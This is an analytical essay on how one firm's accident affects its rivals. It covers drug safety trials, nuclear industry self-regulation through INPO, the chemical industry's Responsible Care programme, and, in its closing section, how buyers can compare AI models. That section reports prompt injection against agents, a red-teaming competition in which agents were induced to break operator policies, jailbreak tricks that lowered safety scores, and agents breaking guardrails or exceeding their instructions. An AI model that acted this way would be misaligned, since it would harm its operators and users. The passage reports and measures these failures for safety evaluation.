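In a randomised trial, unlike in the reports, researchers know how many people received each drug and look for side effects in the same way in every group. Random assignment also keeps sicker patients from being concentrated in one group. The PRECISION trial, which compared celecoxib with naproxen and ibuprofen, shows how much work this takes.

All three drugs are nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers that block an enzyme with two forms, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 also helps protect the stomach, so companies developed drugs that blocked mainly COX-2. They competed on safety over this one hazard, offering the drugs as a way to relieve pain with less stomach damage.

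Merck's COX-2 drug, rofecoxib (Vioxx), turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2009) describes one trial in which patients on rofecoxib had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. In another, with 2,586 patients, 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004. A claim that Vioxx was easier on the stomach could have been accurate and still led patients to a more dangerous drug.

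Pfizer withdrew Bextra in 2005, which left its other COX-2 drug, celecoxib (Celebrex), as the only drug of that class on the American market. The FDA let Pfizer keep selling Celebrex but ordered a trial of its effects on the heart. Nissen (2016), the cardiologist who led the trial, reported the results after ten years' work at 926 centres in 13 countries.

The patients had arthritis, needed a painkiller every day, and had heart disease or a raised risk of it. Neither they nor their doctors knew which drug they were taking. Everyone also received a drug to protect the stomach. The main outcome was a first heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular causes.

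| | Celecoxib | Naproxen | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,072 | 7,969 | 8,040 |
| Average daily dose | 209 mg | 852 mg | 2,045 mg |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 188 (2.3%) | 201 (2.5%) | 218 (2.7%) |
| Serious stomach or bowel events | 86 (1.1%) | 119 (1.5%) | 130 (1.6%) |
| Serious kidney events | 57 (0.7%) | 71 (0.9%) | 92 (1.1%) |

PRECISION was a noninferiority trial, designed to show that celecoxib was not much worse than naproxen or ibuprofen. It compared the drugs using the hazard ratio, which is roughly the rate of events on celecoxib divided by the rate on the other drug. To pass, celecoxib needed a ratio no higher than 1.12 and a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit below 1.33. It passed both comparisons, with a ratio of 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) against naproxen and 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) against ibuprofen.

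Both ranges include 1, so Pfizer could not say that celecoxib was safer for the heart. If the 7% advantage over naproxen were real, detecting it would require about 6,000 events under the counting rule, but the two groups combined had 389. At the rate in the trial, 6,000 events would require about 250,000 patients. The trial did find significantly fewer serious stomach and bowel events with celecoxib than with either of the other drugs.

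### Arguments over PRECISION

The most serious objection is that doctors could raise the dose of ibuprofen or naproxen for any patient in pain, but regulatory limits stopped them from raising the dose of celecoxib for the 90% of patients who had osteoarthritis. Professor Jones, quoted by the limbic, said this would favour celecoxib if all three drugs became more dangerous at higher doses. Celecoxib probably does. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of six trials in which the heart risk with celecoxib was 1.8 times the placebo risk at 200 mg twice a day and 3.1 times at 400 mg twice a day. The average celecoxib dose in PRECISION was about 200 mg a day in total.

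Almost 69% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug, and 27% stopped taking part in follow-up. If people in all three groups stop or switch drugs, the groups become more alike, which makes a finding of noninferiority more likely. Nissen and his fellow investigators therefore ran a second analysis that counted only events that occurred while patients were taking the drug or within 30 days of stopping. It gave a similar ratio of 0.90 against naproxen. This is reassuring, but the patients who stayed on one drug may have differed from those who stayed on another, and the investigators recorded little about why people stopped.

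Events also came in more slowly than expected, so the investigators required fewer of them and, for the second analysis, raised the limit on the range from 1.33 to 1.40. Celecoxib would have passed that analysis under the original limit too, because the top of its range was 1.15 against naproxen and 1.02 against ibuprofen.

Public Citizen's *Testimony Before the FDA's Arthritis Advisory Committee* argued that flaws in the PRECISION trial ruled out any meaningful conclusion about the drugs' relative heart safety. But the FDA's outside advisers voted 15 to 5, with one abstention, that the trial had shown comparable safety, though Pink Sheet reported that many of the yes votes came with reservations. According to FDA's *CDER Statement* (2018), the agency added a narrow version of the result to the label, saying that celecoxib at its lowest dose was similar in heart safety to moderate doses of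 the other two drugs.

That was 20 years after the FDA first approved Celebrex. Generic celecoxib had been on sale since late 2014, and its makers could benefit from the finding without paying for the trial. A company that pays for such a trial also risks proving that its rival's drug is safer. Unsurprisingly, PRECISION took place because a regulator ordered it.

### Doctors choose, and makers must warn them

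Doctors choose prescription drugs for patients, who bear the risk. Doctors can read a trial report better than most patients can, but they learn little about relative safety from their own practice. A doctor with 100 patients like those in PRECISION on celecoxib and another 100 on naproxen would see two or three of the trial's main outcome events in each group in two and a half years. Drugs are therefore largely credence goods even for doctors, which is why misleading slides for doctors matter as much as misleading television advertisements.

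American law makes drug companies liable for failing to warn of a danger, and in most states they owe that warning to the doctor. The leading case is *Wyeth v. Levine*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. Diana Levine lost an arm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The label mentioned the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label protected it from liability. The court disagreed because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's approval.

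Failure-to-warn liability can be very expensive. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims over Vioxx. But a patient who suffers a side effect that the label adequately described will usually recover nothing. In terms of Savage's model, the damages *D* that a company expects to pay depend on what it disclosed as well as on how dangerous the drug is, so it can lower *D* by adding a warning without making the drug safer. It has little reason to offset that warning by claiming to be safer than its rivals.

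### When a rival's drug disappears

Drugs that work the same way may share a hazard, even if competing companies developed and make them separately. After Vioxx, heart problems in trials of other COX-2 drugs suggested that the whole class might be dangerous. The boxed warning on Pfizer's *CELEBREX- celecoxib capsule* label begins with the risks of NSAIDs in general before it mentions Celebrex. Labels like this make a reputation commons part of the product, because every doctor who reads them learns that rival drugs share a danger. Grouping drugs this way can hide differences between them, and Nissen cautioned that each of the more than two dozen other NSAIDs might have its own safety profile.

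Like an air crash, a drug's withdrawal from the market could send customers to rivals or put them off the whole class of product. But patients in pain still need a painkiller, so they can't give up treatment as easily as nervous passengers can stay at home.

After Merck withdrew Vioxx, sales of Pfizer's Celebrex fell from about $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005. The drop can't all be attributed to spillover from Vioxx, because in December 2004 a cancer-prevention trial found a raised heart risk with high doses of Celebrex, and the FDA strengthened the drug's warning the following year. A cleaner test of spillover would need a rival with no bad results of its own. Even after the PRECISION trial, the class warning stayed on the Celebrex label.

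## Nuclear plants and chemical makers: when one firm's accident costs the rest

Spillover is easier to see in nuclear power and chemical manufacturing than with Vioxx and Celebrex, because in each case one company's disaster turned much of the public against the whole industry. Both industries responded by regulating themselves. American nuclear operators set up an inspection body in 1979, and American chemical makers adopted a code of conduct ten years later.

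Nuclear operators and chemical makers had little reason to compete on safety. Households cannot tell which plant generated their electricity, and chemical makers sell largely to one another. An accident mainly threatens workers and neighbours, who may buy nothing from the plant. But one company's accident could damage the reputation of its whole industry, so both industries are a test of whether fear of a rival's accident is enough to make companies cooperate effectively.

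### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radiation. Eighteen months earlier a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators had made the same mistake but recovered in time. The warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

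Barnett and King cite a 1983 study that found the shares of electric utilities as a group lost value after the 1979 accident. Regulators did not approve construction of another new plant until 2012, although they let companies finish and run many already under way. Utilities had already been cancelling orders before the accident.

Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told the heads of other nuclear utilities that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of the industry's response, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this idea. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, draw on Rees to compare nuclear power with banking. They argue that nuclear operators had good reason to fear for the whole industry because a country can make electricity in other ways, while banks could be more confident that governments would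 not let their industry close.

A panel that President Carter appointed after the accident recommended a safety body for the industry, according to Claims Journal. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founders first wanted directors from outside the industry, but others argued that operators would not accept such a board's authority. INPO's directors have instead been chief executives of nuclear utilities.

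### Grades that only the chief executives see

INPO sends teams to its members' plants to assess the staff's knowledge and work, the equipment, the written procedures and the management. The teams then brief the company's chief executive in front of his or her managers. Taylor and Wolak report that INPO carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews between 1980 and 2010, or over 16 per plant. INPO also trains staff and circulates the lessons of incidents, which is how a warning like Davis-Besse's would now reach other plants.

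Once a year, INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every company's latest grade, by name. One chief executive who described the meeting to Rees called it "management by embarrassment". Companies with the top grade, a one, received praise and a plaque. The group then worked down to the fours and fives and discussed their problems frankly.

The embarrassment seems to get executives' attention. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew how his company's two nuclear reactors were doing but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

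INPO originally sent its inspection reports to every company in the industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives worried about how a blunt report might affect them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, said that discussions of problems became more candid.

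Airlines also keep their pooled safety data from the public, but an airline cannot look up a named rival in it. The heads of nuclear companies can see one another's grades, so they know whom to press. Their comparisons have become more exact in recent years. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that all of INPO's stations had begun reporting the same data about three years earlier. INPO sorts the stations into four categories by how much attention they need, and just under 70% were in the category needing the least.

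INPO cannot close a plant, but it can put strong pressure on an owner, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors found that managers there would not enforce standards and that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, gave too little support to the changes the plant needed. A year later they again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but at the next inspection its inspectors still found many faults. INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's senior managers, and the board pushed them into early retirement. Their replacements carried out INPO's reforms.

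The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in March 1987 after learning that control-room staff slept on duty. By the time the executives left, the company was losing money on the idle plant and needed the NRC's permission to restart it. Taylor and Wolak nonetheless present the episode as INPO enforcing its own recommendations.

Insurance adds to the pressure. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, every reactor site must have at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up the site after an accident. The only insurer that sells it, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual, so the operators own it and ultimately pay each other's claims. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers rely on INPO's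 practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Federal law also makes operators share the cost of a large accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of the plant where the accident happens must carry $500 million of insurance for harm to the public. After a severe release of radiation, that operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims can collect compensation more easily.

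If the damage exceeds $500 million, every company with a large reactor pays an equal share of the rest for each reactor it has, up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme covers 95 reactors. A surcharge of up to 5% can follow if that is not enough. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the most that victims could receive, in millions of dollars, at

500 + (95 × 158.0 × 1.05) ≈ 16,300

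or $16.3 billion. No company has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the full amount would take nearly seven years to arrive. Beyond $16.3 billion the industry owes nothing. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims further, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $3 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $2.5 billion is split among the 95 reactors, at about $26 million each. The company that had the accident pays $26 million, and so does a company with one well-run reactor. A company with 20 reactors pays more than $500 million.

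This gives operators a financial reason to watch one another. It also reduces the bill for the company at fault, which in this example pays about 1% of the damage above $500 million. That company would still lose its reactor and have to clean up the site, which cost about $1 billion at Three Mile Island. Savage's *D*, the damages a firm itself would bear, therefore comes more from the wrecked plant than from harm to the neighbours.

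No operator has yet had to pay for another's accident under the act. The largest payout, about $71 million for Three Mile Island, came entirely from the plant's insurance. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, when it capped them at $5 million per reactor. Operators founded INPO four years later because Three Mile Island had frightened them, not because of the shared payments, though these may help keep INPO going.

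Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on the money and may get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. The limit would matter in a disaster on the scale of Fukushima in 2011, where radiation escaped from three reactors and damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three American reactors.

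### How much of the improvement is INPO's

The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since INPO began work. This is weak evidence that INPO made plants safer, because major accidents were already rare. Operators also founded INPO in response to Three Mile Island, so any before-and-after comparison starts from an unusually bad moment.

Unplanned shutdowns are common enough to study. Taylor and Wolak describe a study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) that measured the risk that a normally running plant would shut down unexpectedly. The risk had already been falling as plants gained experience, and after Three Mile Island it fell faster, with the largest drop at the plants that had been the worst performers. Peer pressure on those plants would produce that pattern, but so would stricter regulation, and plants that had an unlucky run of shutdowns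 would tend to have fewer later anyway.

Plants also spend much more of the year producing power than they used to. American reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s, about 60% in the year after Three Mile Island and almost 91% in 2010. The rise began before INPO existed. INPO's own index of plant performance, which includes emergency shutdowns, nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

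Several other changes could account for much of this. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities had set up earlier, developed common safety guidelines and better ways to find worn parts. Mergers reduced the number of companies operating reactors from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, and experienced firms took over plants that small utilities had run alone.

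Running reliably also became more profitable. In 1988 California set the price of power from the Diablo Canyon plant well above the plant's running costs, so the owner earned more when the plant ran more. Other states adopted similar schemes, and some plants began selling into wholesale markets. Taylor and Wolak give typical wholesale prices of $50 to $60 a megawatt-hour and running costs of about $15. At those figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses roughly $1 million each day it is idle. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

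Many of the faults that stop a reactor are also safety problems, so a company that wants to avoid shutdowns has a reason to follow INPO's advice. But the two aims can conflict when electricity prices are high. Taylor and Wolak point out that Texas wholesale prices reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price the same reactor earns almost $3 million an hour, and its owner may be tempted to keep it running with a fault that would ordinarily justify a shutdown.

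INPO probably deserves some credit, because its inspections changed what particular companies did. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every American operator is a member, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and any estimate of INPO's effect depends on assumptions about how the plants would have run without it.

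### Bhopal and the code that followed

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King, and injured many thousands more. Union Carbide's chairman called the accident an issue for the whole industry. Some insurers became reluctant to cover any business connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

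Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable one rose from 40% to 58%. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that people who lived within a few miles of a plant could tell chemical companies apart, but the rest of the public could not.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices in areas such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and talking to neighbours. The codes specified what companies had to work on but not the results they had to achieve. A company that had to reduce waste could redesign a production line or use less paper in its offices.

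Each company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the report, which no outsider had to check. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy allowed it to expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but it had not expelled any at the time of King and Lenox's study.

### What happened to rivals' share prices

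Barnett and King measured whether accidents at one chemical company hurt other companies, and whether Responsible Care changed this. They searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 for accidents at chemical plants and refineries. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme, and accidents that injured nobody because these did not move even the share price of the company that had the accident. That left 92 accidents, and they tracked the shares of 735 companies.

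A share price can fall after an accident merely because the whole market fell. For each company, Barnett and King therefore used the period before the accident to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. The part of a day's return that the market does not explain is

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *BR*ₘ)

where *R* is the return on the company's shares and *R*ₘ the return on the market, and *a* and *B* come from the earlier period. If a company's shares usually match the market, and they fall 0.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. Barnett and King added up these returns over the five days after each accident.

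Before Bhopal, an accident cost other companies in the same business about 0.3% of their share value on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, so between Bhopal and Responsible Care a rival's accident could cost a company almost as much as its own.

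Barnett and King found that the change was not explained by the number of days since Bhopal, as it might have been if investors had calmed down with time. They also found that the programme helped by reducing the harm that a member's accident did to other companies. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. A company that joined was therefore mainly protecting its competitors, including those that had stayed out.

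The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain. Only about 4% of the observations come from that period, which suggests that it includes only a handful of accidents. One accident can move many companies' share prices at once, so including more companies does not make up for having so few accidents.

Investors may have stopped punishing rivals because chemical plants had become safer. They may also have been reassured because members gave thousands of plant tours, informed local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies. Barnett and King favour communication as the explanation, but they did not measure how much members communicated. Share prices reflect investors' expectations about profits and do not measure how many people were hurt.

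### Slower progress on pollution

King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, they divided the pounds released of each chemical by the size of spill that requires emergency reporting. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

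Large plants and some kinds of production naturally emit more. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant should emit given its size and its part of the industry:

*E*\* = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

Here *s* is the plant's size, which they measured by number of employees. They estimated *α*, *β*₁ and *β*₂ separately for each part of the industry in each year. A plant's relative performance is the gap between its actual weighted emissions and *E*\*. A plant that cuts its emissions shows no improvement on this measure if similar plants cut theirs as quickly.

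Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others of their size and type, and afterwards their relative performance improved more slowly than that of non-members. The whole industry nearly halved its weighted emissions over the period, so members were making progress, but no faster than before the programme began, while non-members improved faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of activists and regulators to companies that had not joined.

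The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect in either direction. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more thoroughly than nonmembers.

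### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents rather than emissions at 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%.

An earlier presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counts 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. If more dangerous companies are more likely to join, as King and Lenox found for dirtier ones, this simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was.

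Finger and Gamper-Rabindran dealt with this by looking for something that pushed companies to join but didn't otherwise affect accidents. They used federal rules that forced plants to cut their emissions of certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies under heavy pressure from these rules were more likely to join Responsible Care, because its pledge to reduce pollution required little more than they already had to do. If the pressure affects accidents only by making companies join, comparing accident rates under heavy and light pressure reveals the effect of membership.

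They defend that assumption by noting that separate agencies regulate pollution and worker safety, and that companies usually meet the air rules by burning or absorbing gases before release, which does little to prevent falls or explosions. But a company that replaces old equipment to meet the air rules might also make its plants safer, and the method would then attribute the improvement to Responsible Care.

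The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, almost four times the actual rate at non-members. For accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, which is larger than the estimated reduction for all accidents, even though that total includes them. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and the presentation shows no significant effect on fatal accidents.

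Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared each member's plants with similar plants outside the programme. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Given the actual rate of 1.59, that is a fall of about 30%, which is more plausible and still worth having. But matching accounts only for measured differences, so it might understate the benefit if members' plants were more dangerous in ways the data did not show.

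The accident and pollution studies can both be right. According to the presentation, a chief executive who focuses more on safety can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, which saves the company money on insurance and compensation. Cutting toxic emissions often requires expensive equipment, and a company may gain little from cuts the law doesn't require. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied similar methods to pollution and also concluded that members had not reduced it. Whether a voluntary code works may therefore depend on whether following it saves a company money.

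From 2005 the trade association required every member to get independent certification, the kind of outside check that critics had asked for. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Certification may also change little if companies that do badly face few consequences.

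### Who could punish a laggard

Fear of a rival's accident led both industries to cooperate, but a poorly run nuclear plant faced consequences that a poorly run chemical plant did not. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needed to involve the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because every chief executive at the annual meeting knew that INPO could do so.

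INPO also benefited from having few members, who mostly did not compete with each other. When INPO began, utilities generally sold power in separate territories at prices set by regulators, so an operator lost no customers by helping another fix its plant. King and Lenox's data cover about 1,500 chemical companies, of which only 130 to 160 were in Responsible Care at any time. They made very different products, and many competed for the same buyers. Antitrust law limited their association's power to penalise them.

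Offshore oil drilling shows that spillover may achieve little without a strong regulator. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, an executive at Amoco complained that people judged his company the same way as Exxon. Yet American drillers still had no equivalent of INPO when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The commission that investigated the disaster found, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), that the industry's main lobbying group also wrote the industry's safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". Between 2004 and 2009, workers on offshore rigs in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the difference to regulation and safety culture.

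Private enforcement can work without the threat of government action behind it, at least in a small group. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram describe how the New York Clearing House, an association of commercial banks, helped limit the damage from bank panics. It could inspect, punish and expel its members, who knew one another well and had worked together before. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, could also expel members but did not do so in its early years.

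These cases are few and differ in many ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference mattered. But in all of them, companies had reason to fear one another's failures, and the standards were effective only where someone could inspect a company and penalize it for ignoring the findings.

### Reactor start-ups outside INPO

Some companies developing new reactors now share the nuclear industry's reputation but have few other ties to it. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member of INPO, and firms that design reactors can join its separate programme for suppliers. In April 2026 Camacho reported that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined the supplier programme. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, while Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join. The other four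 did not reply or did not say whether they would join.

INPO has had more success with other newcomers. Its supplier programme included 11 reactor companies, among them TerraPower, X-energy and NuScale, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more.

Start-ups have some good reasons to hesitate. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and many of the new companies have designs but no reactor to inspect. Unlike the old utilities, they also compete with one another for investors and customers. When Gallier asked whether competition made cooperation harder, Place acknowledged that developers wanted to protect their designs.

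Price-Anderson's requirement that operators share the cost of an accident also applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. The owner of a smaller reactor needs between $4.5 million and $74 million of liability insurance, and the federal government pays for further damage until the total reaches $560 million. Owners of small reactors and owners of large ones would not have to contribute after accidents at each other's plants, even though an accident at either kind of plant could turn the public against both.

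Some start-ups may also have less contact with the NRC at first. Companies in the pilot programme can get authorisation for their first reactors from the Department of Energy, and Place said INPO had not settled its role there. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the commission's own. Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to inspect nuclear plants less often. The utilities built that culture over more than 40 years of INPO inspections, and most of the pilot companies have not yet agreed to those inspections.

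## Frontier AI: what buyers can see and what can be compared

Unlike electricity customers, who can't tell which nuclear plant made their power, people who buy access to an AI model choose its developer by name and can look up several published scores first. How well those scores measure safety depends on the kind of harm. Models often fail their own users by giving a false answer or writing faulty code. Outsiders can attack an agent that a business uses, for example by hiding instructions in an email the agent will read. More rarely, a model does severe harm to people who never chose it, because someone misuses it or an agent goes beyond its instructions.

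### False answers and faulty code

A programmer can run a model's code and see whether it works, but a security hole in that code may stay hidden for years. False answers can be just as hard to spot, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to. To that extent, AI models are credence goods, and buyers need someone else to check them.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon on 4%, the lowest rate of any model.

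The test has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which models answer without web search or other tools. Another AI model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so a model with a high rate may still answer more questions correctly than one with a low rate. Out of 100 questions, Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 50. Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which imply that it gets about 65 right and 17 wrong.

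Which of these models is best depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. Suppose each right answer adds 1 to a model's value to the user and each wrong one subtracts *k*. On these figures, and ignoring price, Opus 5.5 is best if *k* is below about 0.6, as it might be when the user can easily check the answers. Carbon is best if *k* is between about 0.6 and 4, and Argon is best if *k* is higher. Buyers therefore have reason to choose differently, as Savage's model requires.

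Luck cannot explain gaps this large. Argon failed to answer about 1,560 questions correctly and guessed on about 62 of them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, it would have guessed on about 920. Anyone with enough questions can rank AI models on guessing within days, whereas researchers would need centuries of flights to rank two large airlines by fatal accidents.

The score is harder to apply to everyday use, because many customers let their models search the web, which the test forbids. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0%, the best possible. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The model that marks the answers comes from OpenAI, one of the companies in the ranking, but OpenAI's own models have high guessing rates, so there is no sign of favouritism.

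Newer models are not always more reliable. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code. A buyer who upgraded automatically could not have known this from the version number.

Agents can also damage their user's own files and accounts. AutomationBench-AA tests for this with 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to complete and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks a guardrail gets zero for the task. But the headline score combines safety with competence. An agent that breaks no guardrails and completes 60% of the objectives in every task scores 60%, the same as one that completes 60% of the tasks perfectly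 and breaks guardrails in all the rest.

### Attacks on a customer's agent

A business cannot judge how well its AI agent resists attack by watching it work, because a vulnerable agent that nobody has attacked looks the same as one that is hard to fool. Testers can check by attacking it on purpose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their operators' policies. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and most agents broke most policies within 10 to 100 attempts.

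That is a success rate of about 3.3% per attempt. An attacker can keep trying, however, and if each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If *s* is 3.3%, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. An agent twice as resistant would still be fooled at least once about 81% of the time. So a test can show convincingly that one agent is twice as hard to fool as another, even though a persistent attacker would probably get through either. Attackers also learn, so an agent's resistance to last year's attacks is a poor guide to how well it will resist next year's.

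Large customers can test an AI agent more thoroughly than small firms can, much as an airline can judge an engine better than its passengers can. They can hire people to attack the agent before they use it, and the results cover the whole system they will run, including the files the agent can open and the actions that need a person's approval. Small firms usually have to rely on public scores, which are only beginning to cover such attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a new safety ranking on 1 December, listed malicious tool calls among the risks to be added to the ranking later.

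### Scores for dangerous requests

The new ranking, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, measures only how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on similar subjects. It combines five tests, one of which uses common tricks to get past a model's refusals. The harmful requests involve things almost everyone condemns, such as weapons, child abuse and attacks on computers. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context.

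A model that refused everything would be useless, so the score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted for two-thirds of the score (an invented figure), a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7%. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 98% of harmless ones would get the same score, although it would comply with ten times as many harmful requests. Most customers would prefer the second model because they make only harmless requests, while the people whom a criminal might hurt would prefer the first.

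MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, took a similar approach with AILuminate. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tested systems on 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, and developers could practise on another 12,000. Automated judges decided which responses broke the rules, and MLCommons compared each system with a reference based on small open models. A system with less than half as many bad responses as the reference earned "very good", and one with more than three times as many earned "poor". No system earned "excellent", which required fewer than one bad response in a thousand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned "very good" and GPT-4o "good".

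These broad grades resemble the bands that crash testers use, but most of the prompts asked openly for something harmful, and someone determined to do harm would probably try a trick. In October 2025 MLCommons published early results from a version that added known tricks for evading refusals, and safety scores for 39 text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

### Grading the companies

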